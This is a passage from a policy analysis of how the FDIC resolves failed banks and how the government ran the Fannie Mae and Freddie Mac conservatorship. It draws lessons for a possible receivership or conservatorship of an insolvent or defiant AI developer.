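About 3,500 American banks have failed since the FDIC was founded in 1933, and the agency now has a routine for closing them. It typically takes over a bank on a Friday evening and reopens the business by Monday morning, often under another bank's name. Before the FDIC existed, unwinding a failed bank took about six years and depositors got back only part of their money, so they had good reason to empty their accounts at the first rumor of trouble. Zhang, a law professor at the University of Michigan, gives this as one of two reasons why banks don't go through ordinary bankruptcy. A government facing an insolvent AI developer might want the same speed, but much of what makes it possible is specific to banks.

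### From trigger to sale

Bank regulators must act when a bank's tangible equity falls to a set share of its total assets. The U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking § 1831o* calls such a bank "critically undercapitalized." Tangible equity is roughly the owners' money, excluding assets like goodwill that can't be sold separately. The FDIC's *Prompt Corrective Action* (2024) puts the share at 2 percent, so a bank with $10 billion in assets becomes critically undercapitalized when its tangible equity falls to $200 million.

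The regulator then has 90 days to appoint a receiver or, if the FDIC agrees, a conservator. It can try something else only if it documents why that would work better and the FDIC agrees, and it must decide again every 90 days. If the bank's capital is still too low, on average, during the calendar quarter that starts 270 days after it fell below the threshold, the regulator has to appoint a receiver. The only exception is for a solvent, improving bank that the heads of both agencies certify as viable. Congress set these deadlines in 1991, after regulators had let many insolvent savings and loans stay open and lose more money.

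Regulators can also act before the ratio falls that far, for example when a bank can't meet withdrawals. The agency that chartered the bank closes it and appoints the FDIC as receiver. The time of day matters because a closing can interrupt payments. In 1974, German regulators closed Herstatt Bank during the working day, after it had received its side of many currency trades but before it had paid the other side in New York. Banks around the world then held back payments to one another. A Friday evening closing gives the receiver a weekend in which few payments are due.

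As soon as it is appointed receiver, the FDIC holds all the rights and powers of the bank and of its shareholders, directors and officers. The U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking § 1821* lets it transfer the bank's assets and debts without the consent of the other parties to the contracts. It can cancel a contract it finds burdensome, and the other party may claim direct losses but not lost profits. Suppliers generally can't enforce a clause that lets them end a contract because the bank has failed. The bank has 30 days to ask a judge to remove the receiver, but judges can do very little to restrain the FDIC's work in the meantime.

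The FDIC must normally choose the option that costs its insurance fund least. In about 71 percent of failures, it has found another bank to take over the deposits and buy some or all of the assets. In another 27 percent, nobody made an acceptable bid, so the FDIC paid the depositors and sold the assets over time. If a large or complicated bank is worth selling but can't be sold over a weekend, the FDIC can set up a bridge bank. The FDIC appoints its five to ten directors, sets the senior managers' pay and keeps the bank serving customers while it looks for a buyer. A bridge bank's charter lasts two years, and the FDIC can grant up to three one-year extensions.

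Lenders with collateral are paid out of that collateral. The receiver uses whatever else it collects to pay its own expenses, then depositors, then general creditors, then holders of junior debt, and finally shareholders, who usually get nothing. Once the FDIC has paid the insured depositors, it takes over their claims, with the same priority.

### Silicon Valley Bank and IndyMac

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had about $209 billion in assets and $175 billion in deposits at the end of 2022. Most of its customers were technology companies and their investors, and more than 90 percent of the deposits were above the $250,000 insurance limit. The bank had put much of this money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. On Wednesday, March 8, 2023, it announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales and a plan to raise capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion on Thursday, and California's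 regulator closed the bank on Friday morning. The 2 percent trigger played no part, because SVB still looked well capitalized by the official measures, which excluded most of its bond losses.

At first the FDIC followed its usual procedure. It created a small temporary bank to pay the insured deposits and told uninsured depositors to expect a partial payment the following week. Over the weekend, other banks of similar size began to suffer runs. On Sunday, March 12, the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC invoked an exception to the least-cost rule, which applies when a failure threatens the whole financial system, and promised to protect every depositor but not shareholders. On Monday the FDIC moved all the deposits into a bridge bank.

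Two weeks later, First Citizens, a North Carolina bank about half SVB's former size, took over the bridge bank's remaining $119 billion in deposits. It bought about $72 billion of assets at a $16.5 billion discount, and the FDIC agreed to share some of the losses on them. The FDIC kept roughly $90 billion of securities and other assets to sell later. It estimated the cost to the insurance fund at about $20 billion and recovered the part spent protecting uninsured depositors by charging other banks.

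A $20 billion loss spread evenly over $119 billion in deposits would have cost each depositor about 17 cents on the dollar. Most companies could survive that, but many could not survive losing access to their accounts when they had to pay their staff. An AI developer's customers would face a similar problem.

IndyMac, a California mortgage lender with about $32 billion in assets, took longer to sell. Regulators closed it on July 11, 2008, during a housing crash, when buyers for a mortgage lender were scarce. The FDIC put the old bank into receivership and moved most of the business into a new one, IndyMac Federal, which it ran as conservator. The FDIC paused foreclosures and offered struggling borrowers easier terms, partly to show other lenders that this could cost less than seizing homes. A group of private investors bought the business in March 2009 and renamed it OneWest.

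IndyMac is a poor precedent for returning a company to its owners, even though the FDIC called itself a conservator. The shareholders lost the bank on the first day, and the FDIC used the conservatorship to wait for a buyer. Waiting added to the cost, which the FDIC first estimated at $4 billion to $8 billion and put at $10.7 billion by the time of the sale, although falling house prices probably explain much of the increase.

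| Bank | Closed | Time until a buyer took over | Buyer | Estimated cost to the fund at sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndyMac | July 11, 2008 | About 8 months | Private investors | $10.7 billion |
| Silicon Valley Bank | March 10, 2023 | 17 days | First Citizens | $20 billion |
| First Republic | May 1, 2023 | Same day | JPMorgan Chase | $13 billion |

### Receivership for companies that are not banks

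When the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, the FDIC could not take it over because Lehman was not an insured bank. Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 extended FDIC receivership to large financial companies, including the parent companies of banks. Two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board and two-thirds of the FDIC's board must recommend the receivership, and the Treasury Secretary must then approve it in consultation with the president. The Secretary has to find, among other things, that the company is in default or close to it, that ordinary bankruptcy would seriously harm financial stability, and that no private rescue is available.

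If the company's board objects, the Secretary files a petition under seal with the federal district court in Washington. The judge has 24 hours to decide whether the Secretary acted arbitrarily in finding that the company is a financial company and that it is in default or in danger of it. If the judge doesn't rule by then, the petition is granted automatically, and an appeal doesn't stop the takeover. This speed is useful in a bank run, but it leaves the judge barely enough time to read the company's accounts and not enough to check them.

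The receiver's appointment expires after three years. The FDIC can extend it twice, by a year each time, and after that only to finish lawsuits. The FDIC can borrow from the Treasury to keep the business going, and it must repay the loan from the company's assets. If those fall short, it must charge both creditors who received extra payments and other large financial companies. The FDIC prefers to put only the parent company into receivership. The subsidiaries that serve customers move to a bridge company and keep operating, while the parent's shareholders and unsecured creditors absorb the losses.

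Dodd-Frank also requires the largest firms to write resolution plans, or "living wills", that explain how they could go bankrupt without harming everyone else. In the early years, preparing a plan cost a firm between $500,000 and $105 million a year.

Nobody has ever used Title II or put a living will into effect. In 2023, regulators instead chose to "bail out first, rationalize later", as Zhang puts it in *The Mike Tyson Theory of Financial Regulation*. Zhang gives two reasons the tools have gone unused. First, both deal with one firm at a time, so they can't calm a panic in which depositors everywhere fear for their own banks. Second, even when only one firm is in trouble, officials can't be sure of that over a weekend, and they are reluctant to try an untested tool when a mistake could cause a depression and well-connected investors are calling for a rescue.

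SVB is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Title II excludes insured banks, so the FDIC could have used it only on SVB's parent company, which filed for bankruptcy a week after the bank closed. For the bank, the FDIC used a receivership, a bridge bank and a sale. SVB's 2022 resolution plan had listed the sale of the whole bank as an option. The bailout was the protection of uninsured depositors, which needed approval from the same two boards and the same Secretary as Title II does, so the number of approvals evidently wasn't the obstacle.

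Credit Suisse is much better evidence for Zhang. A year before the bank collapsed, the Swiss regulator had described its emergency plans as "effective and ready to implement". When the run came, the authorities arranged a takeover by UBS rather than use those plans. The takeover came with $108 billion from the central bank and a public guarantee against losses. Yet seven weeks after SVB failed, with markets still nervous, the FDIC closed First Republic, which was larger than SVB, and sold it before its branches opened. Officials seem willing to use receivership in a crisis if they have done it many times before. That fits Zhang's recommendation to let regulators practice on firms just below the largest.

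New Consensus wants to create an agency called FDIC-Tech for failing technology companies. Its first important case might be a frontier AI developer that fails during a market crash, when every official involved would be tempted to lend the company money and hope it recovers. The agency would need to practice first on small AI companies that fail in ordinary times.

### What a receiver would sell

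An insolvent AI developer would go to bankruptcy court today, because Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act covers only companies that get at least 85 percent of their revenue from financial activities. But Congress could write a similar law for AI developers, as it wrote Title II for financial companies after Lehman failed. The bank procedure shows which parts would be difficult.

A weekend sale works for banks partly because their assets are familiar. A bidder can value a portfolio of mortgages from a spreadsheet. An AI developer's receiver would be selling model weights, training data, customer contracts, software, a brand and perhaps some chips. A careful bidder would want to test the model, but handing over a copy would give away the main asset. The receiver could protect the weights by letting bidders send questions to the model on machines the receiver controls, but setting this up would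 take more than a weekend. The sale also could not include the researchers, who might take other jobs within days.

A receiver with the FDIC's powers could cancel commitments to buy computing that the company no longer needed, leaving the cloud companies with a claim for only their direct losses. It could also enforce the contracts it wanted to keep, as long as it paid the bills. If the company had promised to buy far too much computing, the power to cancel could be worth more to a buyer than the model's weights.

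Rival developers and cloud companies are the obvious buyers because they can run the models and already know the business. A private equity fund might have the money but would still need engineers and computing power. A foreign buyer would face a national security review.

In a bank sale, the FDIC has to get the highest return it can and treat bidders consistently. These rules make sense for mortgages, but if a receiver were selling model weights that could help someone carry out a cyberattack, they would push it toward the highest bidder regardless of that bidder's security. A law for AI developers should let the receiver reject bidders with poor security before it compares prices, and should protect the receiver from lawsuits by creditors who wanted the extra money.

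Selling the failed developer to a rival would probably concentrate the industry, but so would closing it. Suppose, as a made-up example, that four developers each have a quarter of the market. Competition agencies measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding up the results, which gives a total of 2,500 here. If one developer fails and a rival buys it and keeps all its customers, the total rises to 3,750. The US agencies normally presume that a merger is unlawful if it leaves the total above 1,800 after a rise of more than 100 points. But if the failed developer closes and its customers divide equally among the survivors, the total rises to about 3,333, so most of the increase would happen without the sale. Of these options, only a sale to a newcomer that keeps all the customers would leave the total at 2,500.

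The weights may contribute little to the concentration. If jhallard is right that a model cut off from its lab falls behind within a quarter, a rival with a better model would have little use for the old one and would gain more from the customers, data and computing contracts. A receiver can sell a mortgage only once, but it could license the same model to several companies. That would help competition but leave more copies to guard. The receiver should not publish the weights just to keep the market open, since nobody could take them back if the model turned out to be dangerous.

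The First Republic sale suggests that officials will accept a more concentrated market when they are in a hurry. The law normally bars a bank that holds more than 10 percent of the country's deposits, as JPMorgan did, from buying another bank, but it makes an exception for failing banks. Competition law has a similar defense for buying a failing company when no other available buyer would harm competition less. A receiver with two days to find a buyer will rarely find a less harmful one, so a longer bridge period may be the best protection against a sale to the largest rival.

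### Customers without deposits

An AI developer has no exact equivalent of a bank's insured depositors. A company that has paid in advance for access to a model is owed money, but it would rank with the general creditors. A hospital that pays monthly might be owed nothing, even though it would suffer badly if the model went offline. The hospital needs the service to continue until it has switched to another supplier, and a bankruptcy judge could not ensure that by giving it higher priority among the creditors.

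Congress would have to create the equivalent of deposit insurance by requiring the receiver to keep certain services running for a fixed time. The guarantee would need limits, as deposit insurance does. It might last six months and cover only the models already used by hospitals, banks and utilities that had registered their dependence in advance. Serving these customers would then count as one of the receiver's own expenses, which it pays before paying any creditor without collateral.

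Guaranteed access would give customers such as hospitals less reason to pay for a backup, even if no developer failed. Insured depositors likewise have less incentive to watch what their banks are doing, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Sixth Report Pursuant to Section 202(e)* (2025). Congress could limit the guarantee to customers that had tested a replacement, though small hospitals might struggle to do this.

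### Paying for the service

A bank's receiver can usually reopen the bank the Monday after it fails because depositors trust the insurance fund and leave their money there. An AI developer has no such fund, and its cloud suppliers would expect to be paid every month.

The receiver would first save money by stopping the training of new models. Suppose, again with made-up figures, that a developer earns $2 billion a month and spends $1.2 billion serving its customers and another $1.5 billion on research and training. It loses $700 million a month. Without the research and training it would make $800 million, and the receiver could keep the service going without public money. But if serving customers costs $2.4 billion a month, the receiver would lose $400 million a month even after stopping all research, or $2.4 billion over a six-month transition. Before they appoint a receiver, officials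 need to know whether the developer's revenue covers the cost of serving its customers, and outsiders can't easily tell.

The saving would also stop the company from being a frontier developer, since researchers would leave and its models would become outdated. This would matter little if the goal is to give hospitals six months to move, but a great deal if the government wanted the lab to stay ahead.

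If the service runs at a loss, the money could come from a lender who would be repaid before other creditors, from higher prices, from Congress, or from the option New Consensus favors, a levy on the industry. The FDIC charged the cost of protecting SVB's uninsured depositors to an estimated 114 banking organizations, most of them healthy. A levy on AI companies would fall on a few firms that own parts of one another and might be in trouble at the same time. A reserve collected in good years would be safer. Each developer with registered customers could keep enough money to cover several months of serving costs in an account that its other creditors could not reach.

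Ramzanali opposes bailouts and would rather spend public money on a public cloud, a government-run computing service made up of data centers bought after a crash. The most likely sellers are smaller cloud firms and the special-purpose companies that own individual data centers, many of them deep in debt. Federal laboratories and state computing programs could buy their buildings and chips at a steep discount and offer the computing to researchers. Ramzanali warns public bidders not to push up prices, since that would help the lenders, whom the plan is meant not to rescue.

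The plan could leave the public with something useful after a crash, but it would not keep a failed developer's models running, because the developer owns the weights and the sellers own the machines. Some of the machines may never reach an auction. Ramzanali describes an $8 billion data center for Anthropic whose financing Google has guaranteed. If Anthropic stopped paying, Google would have a strong reason to find another use for the building. A bankruptcy sale can also take months, and a hospital may need the model immediately. The proposals could work together if a receiver kept the service going for those months and then licensed the model to run on the public cloud. That would be a much smaller commitment than the national laboratories that Schneier and Sanders propose.

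Governments also find it hard to keep a promise not to bail out companies. Congress passed Dodd-Frank to end bailouts, but regulators still rescued SVB's uninsured depositors. If a government promises not to rescue an AI developer but has no other way to keep hospitals supplied with its service, it will probably break that promise. A funded receivership would make the promise more believable, because officials could keep the service running while letting shareholders and lenders lose their money.

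Such a receivership would probably end on time, partly because of the legal deadlines but mainly because the company doesn't survive. SVB became part of First Citizens, IndyMac became OneWest, and First Republic became part of JPMorgan. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking § 5390*, a Title II receiver must liquidate the company and can't restore it to health. Once the receiver has sold the business, the government no longer has a company to run, and the old shareholders can't take it back.

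## Taking over a company to preserve it, as with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

A conservator, unlike a receiver, is supposed to preserve a company so that it can be given back. The largest American conservatorship began in September 2008, when the government took over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Both survived and now make large profits, but the government still controls them more than eighteen years later.

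Congress created Fannie Mae in 1938 and Freddie Mac in 1970 to make home loans easier to get. They buy mortgages from lenders, who can then make new loans, rather than lending to home buyers themselves. They bundle the mortgages into securities for investors and, for a fee, guarantee to pay the investors if a homeowner stops paying. Both companies had private shareholders, but investors assumed that the government would rescue them, so the companies could borrow almost as cheaply as the Treasury. They used much of the borrowed money to buy mortgage securities for themselves.

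By 2007 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had mortgage portfolios worth about $5 trillion, almost half of the national market. When house prices collapsed, they lost more in one year than they had earned in the previous 37, according to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Collins v. Yellen* (2021). They were still solvent in the summer of 2008, but many people feared that they would default and take the housing market down with them.

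### The 2008 law

In July 2008 Congress passed the Housing and Economic Recovery Act, which created the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) to regulate Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The act let the agency's director appoint the agency as their conservator or receiver. The U.S. Code's *Authority over critically undercapitalized regulated entities* lists twelve grounds for doing so. Most are financial, such as owing more than the company owns or being likely to be unable to pay creditors. But the director can also act if a company willfully violates a final cease-and-desist order, hides its books or refuses to let examiners see them.

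Those last grounds are useful to anyone drafting a law for AI developers, because they resemble the disobedience trigger that seems best for a solvent lab. Congress has already accepted, for one industry, that defying a regulator can justify taking over a solvent company. The precedent is weak, though, because the FHFA did not need these grounds in 2008, and Fannie and Freddie hold federal charters with special privileges, while AI developers are ordinary companies.

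A company can also consent to conservatorship, through its board or its shareholders. Shareholders and creditors can't hold directors liable for agreeing in good faith. The boards of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac both consented in September 2008, after Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson made clear that the government would act with or without them. Because they consented, the government didn't have to argue about whether two solvent companies met any of the other conditions. The directors of an AI developer would probably consent too, if the alternative were a public fight with the government and the law protected them from shareholder lawsuits.

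The conservator gets much the same powers over the company as the FDIC gets over a failed bank. But it is supposed to use them to put the company in a "sound and solvent condition" and conserve its property. No other federal agency may direct or supervise the conservator.

Congress set no date by which a conservatorship must end, and no test of financial health that would require the FHFA to end it. But the director must put a company into receivership if its debts exceed its assets for 60 days, or if it generally fails to pay its debts for 60 days. To keep Fannie and Freddie out of receivership during the housing crash, a conservator therefore needed someone to cover any shortfall in their assets every quarter.

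Like a failed bank, the company has 30 days to challenge the appointment before a federal judge, but its shareholders have no such right. Both companies' boards consented to the appointment, and neither company challenged it. Apart from that challenge, "no court may take any action to restrain or affect" the agency's work as conservator unless the law specifically allows the review or the director asks for it.

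### The terms of September 2008

The day after the FHFA's director appointed the agency as conservator, it signed a funding agreement with the Treasury on behalf of each company. Federal officials were therefore on both sides of each agreement, and nobody negotiated for the shareholders.

The Treasury promised each company up to $100 billion, to draw on in any quarter when its debts exceeded its assets. In return it received a million senior preferred shares in each company, which come ahead of all other stock. These gave the Treasury four things:

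- A liquidation preference, which is the sum the Treasury must receive before other shareholders get anything if the company is liquidated. It began at $1 billion per company and rose by a dollar for every dollar drawn.
- A cash dividend of 10 percent a year on that preference.
- Warrants, or long-term options, to buy up to 79.9 percent of each company's common stock for almost nothing. They expire on September 7, 2028.
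- A regular fee for keeping the money available, which the Treasury could waive and did.

The warrants alone would have taken away most of the existing owners' stake. Someone with 10 percent of the common stock would have been left with about 2 percent after the Treasury exercised them.

The companies needed more money than planned. The Treasury doubled its commitment in May 2009, and that December it promised to cover whatever they needed through 2012. The dividend increased the amount they had to draw. A company that had drawn $50 billion owed $5 billion a year. If it didn't have the cash, it drew another $5 billion to pay the Treasury, and the next year it owed $5.5 billion. By mid-2012 the two companies had drawn over $187 billion, of which $26 billion had gone back to the Treasury as dividends.

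### The net worth sweep

In August 2012 the FHFA and the Treasury replaced the 10 percent dividend with a new formula, known as the net worth sweep. At the end of each quarter, each company would pay the Treasury its entire net worth above a small reserve, which started at $3 billion and was due to shrink to zero by 2018. With a $3 billion reserve, a company with a net worth of $10 billion would pay $7 billion, and one with $2 billion would pay nothing.

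The companies recovered soon afterwards. In 2013 they paid the Treasury $130 billion, compared with about $19 billion under the old dividend. Part of that payment came from an accounting gain, because the companies restored to their books tax benefits they had written off during the crisis. The first two columns of figures below compare the payments reported in *Collins* with the old dividend. The last column is a rough calculation of what the companies would still have owed if the bailout had been an ordinary loan at 10 percent, with every payment above the interest reducing the debt.

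| Year | Paid under the sweep | Old 10 percent dividend | Balance left on an ordinary loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $130 billion | $19 billion | $78 billion |
| 2014 | $40 billion | $19 billion | $46 billion |
| 2015 | $16 billion | $19 billion | $34 billion |
| 2016 | $15 billion | $19 billion | $23 billion |

By the end of 2016, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had repaid none of the bailout, because their dividends did not reduce the liquidation preference. If the bailout had been a loan, they would have repaid nearly 90 percent of it by then.

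The official reason for the sweep was that the dividend might use up the Treasury's commitment, which would again have a limit after 2012. The sweep removed that danger, and in 2015 and 2016 the companies paid less than they would have under the old terms. But preserving the commitment does not seem to have required taking all the profits in good years. The agencies could also have removed the danger with a much milder change, by setting the dividend at 10 percent or the company's spare net worth, whichever was lower. They adopted a very similar formula in 2021 for future dividends.

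Later amendments let the companies keep more money. In 2017 the Treasury restored the $3 billion reserves, and in 2019 it raised them to $25 billion for Fannie and $20 billion for Freddie. In January 2021 it suspended cash dividends until the companies had built up the capital their regulator requires. In exchange, the liquidation preference rises by one dollar for every dollar they keep.

### What the shareholders won and lost

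Three shareholders sued in 2016, arguing that a conservator's job was to restore the companies and that handing nearly all their net worth to the Treasury did the opposite. In *Collins*, the Supreme Court held that the FHFA had the power to agree to these transfers, and that the bar on court interference therefore blocked the claim.

The result depended on wording in the statute that lets the FHFA act in the best interests of the company "or the Agency", while a typical conservator must act in the best interests of the company. The Supreme Court read this wording to include the interests of the public the agency serves. The justices accepted that the sweep ensured the companies would never build up capital, repay the Treasury and leave conservatorship. They allowed it anyway because the agency could reasonably have thought it was good for people who depend on a stable mortgage market.

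If Congress copied this language for AI developers, a conservator could move a lab's chips and researchers from serving paying customers to a government project. The owners would have little hope of stopping this as long as the conservator could describe it as part of rehabilitating the company in a way that served the public. Deleting the language would protect owners better, but it might also prevent the conservator from holding back a profitable but dangerous model. Congress could instead list the public purposes that may override the company's interests, so that judges would have a specific standard to enforce.

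The shareholders won their second claim but gained little from it. Congress had allowed the president to fire the FHFA's director only for cause, and the justices held that this restriction was unconstitutional. President Biden replaced the director, Mark Calabria, a leading advocate of ending the conservatorships, on the day of the ruling.

The statute still bars other agencies from supervising the conservator, but this protects its independence much less now that the president can fire its head. An AI conservator built on the same model would answer to the president, even if Congress declared it independent. That strengthens the case for a controller whom a court appoints and can remove.

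Other shareholders sued for breach of contract, a claim that the bar on court interference did not block. In August 2023, a federal jury in Washington found that the FHFA had breached the duty of good faith implied in the shareholders' contracts when it agreed to the sweep. The jury awarded $612 million, mostly to holders of older preferred stock. The trial judge upheld the verdict in March 2025, and the agency appealed. Even if the award survives, it is only about 0.5% of the extra $124 billion that the Treasury collected from 2013 to 2016, and it doesn't hasten the end of the conservatorship.

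### Why the companies can't earn their way out

The companies now keep their profits, so in principle they could build up enough capital to leave conservatorship. Real Estate Roundtable's *Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, and the Future of Housing Finance*, a briefing from a property industry group, puts their combined net worth at $179 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which is $149 billion short of the required $328 billion.

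The Treasury Department's *Notes to the FY 2025 Financial Statements* record that its liquidation preference rose by about $27 billion in the year to September 2025, to $360 billion. The preference grows by the amount of earnings the companies keep, so they are retaining roughly $27 billion a year. At that rate they would close the gap in five and a half years, in late 2031. The regulator's measure is stricter, because it doesn't count the Treasury's senior preferred shares as capital.

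But saving doesn't help the other shareholders. The estimates below assume that the preference kept growing at the same pace after September 2025.

| | Early 2026 | Late 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' net worth | $179 billion | $328 billion |
| Treasury's liquidation preference | about $374 billion | about $523 billion |
| Amount by which the preference exceeds net worth | about $195 billion | about $195 billion |

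Every dollar of profit adds a dollar to the companies' net worth and a dollar to the Treasury's liquidation preference, so the gap between the two never closes. If the companies reached the capital requirement, they would resume paying cash dividends equal to 10 percent of the preference or the growth in their net worth, whichever was lower. Ten percent of the $523 billion preference is about $52 billion a year, nearly twice what the companies now earn, so the lower amount would be the growth in net worth and the Treasury would again take all the profits.

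New investors could supply the missing capital sooner, but they won't buy shares that rank behind the Treasury's $374 billion claim. Before the companies can really leave conservatorship, the Treasury has to give up that claim, exchange it for ordinary shares or wipe out the other shareholders.

The Congressional Budget Office's *Seven Things to Know About CBO's Budgetary Treatment* (2025) describes the companies as already "effectively owned" by the Treasury. *Investors face major losses if Fannie, Freddie conservatorships end* (2025) summarizes the office's comparison of two ways to end the conservatorships. In the first, the Treasury would convert its preferred shares into common stock, let the companies sell new shares to raise capital, and sell its own shares over time. It would collect about $170 billion. In the second, the FHFA would put the companies into receivership, move their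 business into new companies, and sell shares in those. The Treasury would collect $206 billion. Other shareholders would then get nothing unless the Treasury chose to give up some of its money.

The extra $36 billion presumably comes mostly from the old shareholders, who would keep a small part of the companies in a conversion but could lose everything in a receivership, even though both companies are profitable. Either route would end state control without returning most of the companies to their earlier owners.

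Bill Ackman, a hedge fund manager whose fund has long held shares in both companies, proposes a third route. He argues that the companies have paid the Treasury $300 billion on advances of $191 billion, so the government should treat the debt as repaid and relist their shares on a major exchange (McAlinden, 2026, *Democrats could weaponize Fannie and Freddie in future, says Ackman*). This is close to what the *Collins* shareholders asked for. The loan calculation above gives it some support, but the Treasury would be giving up a very valuable contractual claim, and much of the benefit would go to investors who bought the shares cheaply after the takeover, which few politicians would want to defend.

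Any sale may also look like a loss. The Treasury valued its stake at $374.5 billion in September 2025. Its warrants had risen from about $8 billion to $79 billion in a year because the companies' share prices rose, probably because investors hoped the companies would leave conservatorship. If the Treasury sold everything for the $206 billion the budget office expects, it would have to report a loss of about $168 billion, even though it has already recovered the cash it put into the rescue.

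### Mortgage rates and the merged security

An exit could also make mortgages more expensive. Fannie and Freddie guarantee more than $6.6 trillion of securities, which investors treat as being as safe as government debt. If investors doubted the government's support, they would want higher returns, and home buyers would pay for them. The Real Estate Roundtable estimates that mortgage rates could rise by 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points without a legal guarantee, which would cost a typical buyer $500 to $2,000 a year.

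Mortgage rates might not rise if the conservatorship ends. The Treasury's funding commitment, which has $254 billion left and no expiration date, could continue after the companies leave conservatorship, and Ackman expects rates to fall after a release. But an official who ends the conservatorship takes the blame if rates rise the next month, and can avoid that risk by leaving it in place.

The conservator's own reforms are another obstacle. Before 2019, Fannie's and Freddie's securities traded separately, and Freddie's usually sold for less, partly because there were fewer of them. The FHFA had the companies align their products. For example, Freddie began paying investors after 55 days, as Fannie already did, instead of 45. Since June 2019 investors have traded a single Uniform Mortgage-Backed Security, which has made trading easier and cheaper. A buyer under the standard contract doesn't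 choose which company's guarantee comes with the security.

This works only while investors consider the two guarantees equally good. If one company looked weaker after an exit, sellers would deliver its securities whenever they could, buyers would lower their offers, and the market might have to split again. The Treasury Market Practices Group's *Theoretical Implications for Agency MBS Market Liquidity and Functioning* (2026), written by a New York Fed-sponsored panel of market professionals, notes that current guidelines explain how to combine the securities but not how to separate them. Investors would also have to decide what to do with existing securities that mix the two.

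The merger was a sensible reform, but it made an exit harder, so good management may not lead naturally to one. A conservator at an AI developer could create the same kind of problem by moving the lab's models onto government computers or combining its security systems with a rival's. Either step might make the models safer while making the company harder to separate again.

### Income, accounting and Congress

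The sweep gave the government a direct financial reason to keep control. The Treasury has received no cash dividends in recent years, but it still gets money from the companies' business. In 2011 Congress paid for a temporary payroll tax cut by adding a tenth of a percentage point to the fees the companies charge for their guarantees. The tax cut expired long ago, but Congress extended the extra fee to 2032. It raised $6.4 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. Congress could keep charging it after the conservatorships end, though private owners would lobby against it, which a conservator doesn't do.

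The label "temporary" is also convenient because it lets the Treasury leave the companies' assets and debts out of the government's consolidated accounts, on the grounds that the relationship is "not expected to be permanent". The companies have $7.7 trillion in assets and presumably owe nearly as much. Budget analysts disagree with leaving them out. The Congressional Budget Office's *CBO's Budgetary Treatment of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac* treats them as effectively government entities, but the administration decides what goes into the official budget.

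Paulson had called the takeover a "time out" while policymakers decided what the companies should become. Congress never decided, and it passed no legislation after the Treasury asked for it in 2019 as part of a proposal to return the companies to private ownership. Only Congress can create the explicit, paid-for guarantee that would calm the mortgage market, so an administration that returns them to private ownership without legislation has to accept more risk. Meanwhile, mortgages remain available, so most voters have no reason to notice who controls the companies.

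### Using the companies for other purposes

On January 8, 2026, the FHFA's director, Bill Pulte, announced that Fannie and Freddie would buy $200 billion of mortgage securities. President Trump had ordered the purchases to bring down mortgage rates. More demand raises the price of the securities, which lowers the return investors get and, in time, the rate borrowers pay.

The order partly reversed one of the conservatorship's main achievements. Losses on the companies' own investments had helped to ruin them in 2008, when they held about $1.6 trillion of these investments. Under government control, they had cut this to $247 billion by November 2025. The new purchases would raise it by about 80 percent, to $447 billion, just under the $450 billion limit in their agreements with the Treasury. The panel of market professionals could not tell how far the companies would protect themselves against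 changes in interest rates, a risk that such portfolios had carried before.

The effect on borrowers was brief. *How Policymakers Can Lower Mortgage Costs and Increase Housing Affordability*, by the large bond investor PIMCO, reports that the 30-year rate fell below 6 percent for the first time in more than three years and then rebounded, partly because of the conflict with Iran. The order may still have kept rates somewhat lower than they would otherwise have been, since the war pushed them up. But private owners would hardly have taken on $200 billion of investments to lower mortgage rates. GBH's *Privatizing Fannie Mae is risky* (2026) notes that the order made the timing of any return to private ownership less certain.

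Democrats also used the companies for policy aims. In 2023, under President Biden, the FHFA changed the companies' fees according to borrowers' credit scores and down payments, and conservatives complained that careful borrowers were subsidizing risky ones. Ackman now urges Republicans to release the companies before a Democratic president can use them against the party. This argument could persuade an administration that expects to lose the next election, but one that expects to win has an incentive to keep the companies so it can continue using them for its own aims.

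In June 2026 Pulte took on a second job as acting head of US intelligence. Martinez (2026), in *Fannie, Freddie shares dip as Pulte's added role raises questions*, reported that analysts expected this to delay privatization further. Jay Clayton held the intelligence post by October, but a similar overlap would be dangerous in an AI conservatorship. If the same person ran the spy agencies and a frontier AI developer, nobody at the developer would be in a position to refuse an improper request for surveillance. A law could forbid the conservator from holding any other government office.

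In August 2026 the administration also dismissed about a dozen Fannie Mae officials well below board level, according to National Mortgage News' *Trump administration dismisses a dozen officials from Fannie Mae* (2026). An official said that all the departures were involuntary and that the growing ability of AI had made some of the jobs unnecessary. Even if every dismissal was justified, employees could see that the White House had influence over who worked there. Researchers at an AI developer in the same position might quit before finding out whether they would be dismissed too.

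### The attempt to leave in 2025 and 2026

When Trump returned to office in 2025, people around him wanted to end the conservatorships. In January the FHFA announced that it would ask for public comments on how to end them. Pulte spent much of the year talking about a stock offering, and Trump hinted at combining the companies under a "Great American Mortgage Corporation". Investors could have bought shares in the new corporation while the government kept partial control, so the offering would have raised money without really being an exit from conservatorship.

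The Trump administration has put off releasing Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac from conservatorship. On October 20, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "the next year, the year after, we will be tackling the ownership structure" (Mueller, 2026, *Trump administration punts on releasing Fannie, Freddie*). He had said earlier that any plan depends on its effect on mortgage rates. By mid-November, Pascus (2026), in *How the push to privatization fell apart*, described the effort as over.

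Finkelstein (2026), in *GSEs' futures to remain uncertain, possibly for years*, cites the analyst Bose George, who thinks the time available in 2027 to return to the subject is already shrinking as attention moves to the 2028 election. Ackman still considers the end of 2027 realistic.

The closest thing to a deadline for ending the conservatorships is September 7, 2028, when the Treasury's warrants for the companies' common stock expire. The government valued the warrants at $79 billion and will not want to lose them, but it can exercise them for almost nothing or agree with the FHFA to extend them. It has to decide by then who will own the common stock, and it could do that while continuing to run the companies.

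### What the conservatorship achieved

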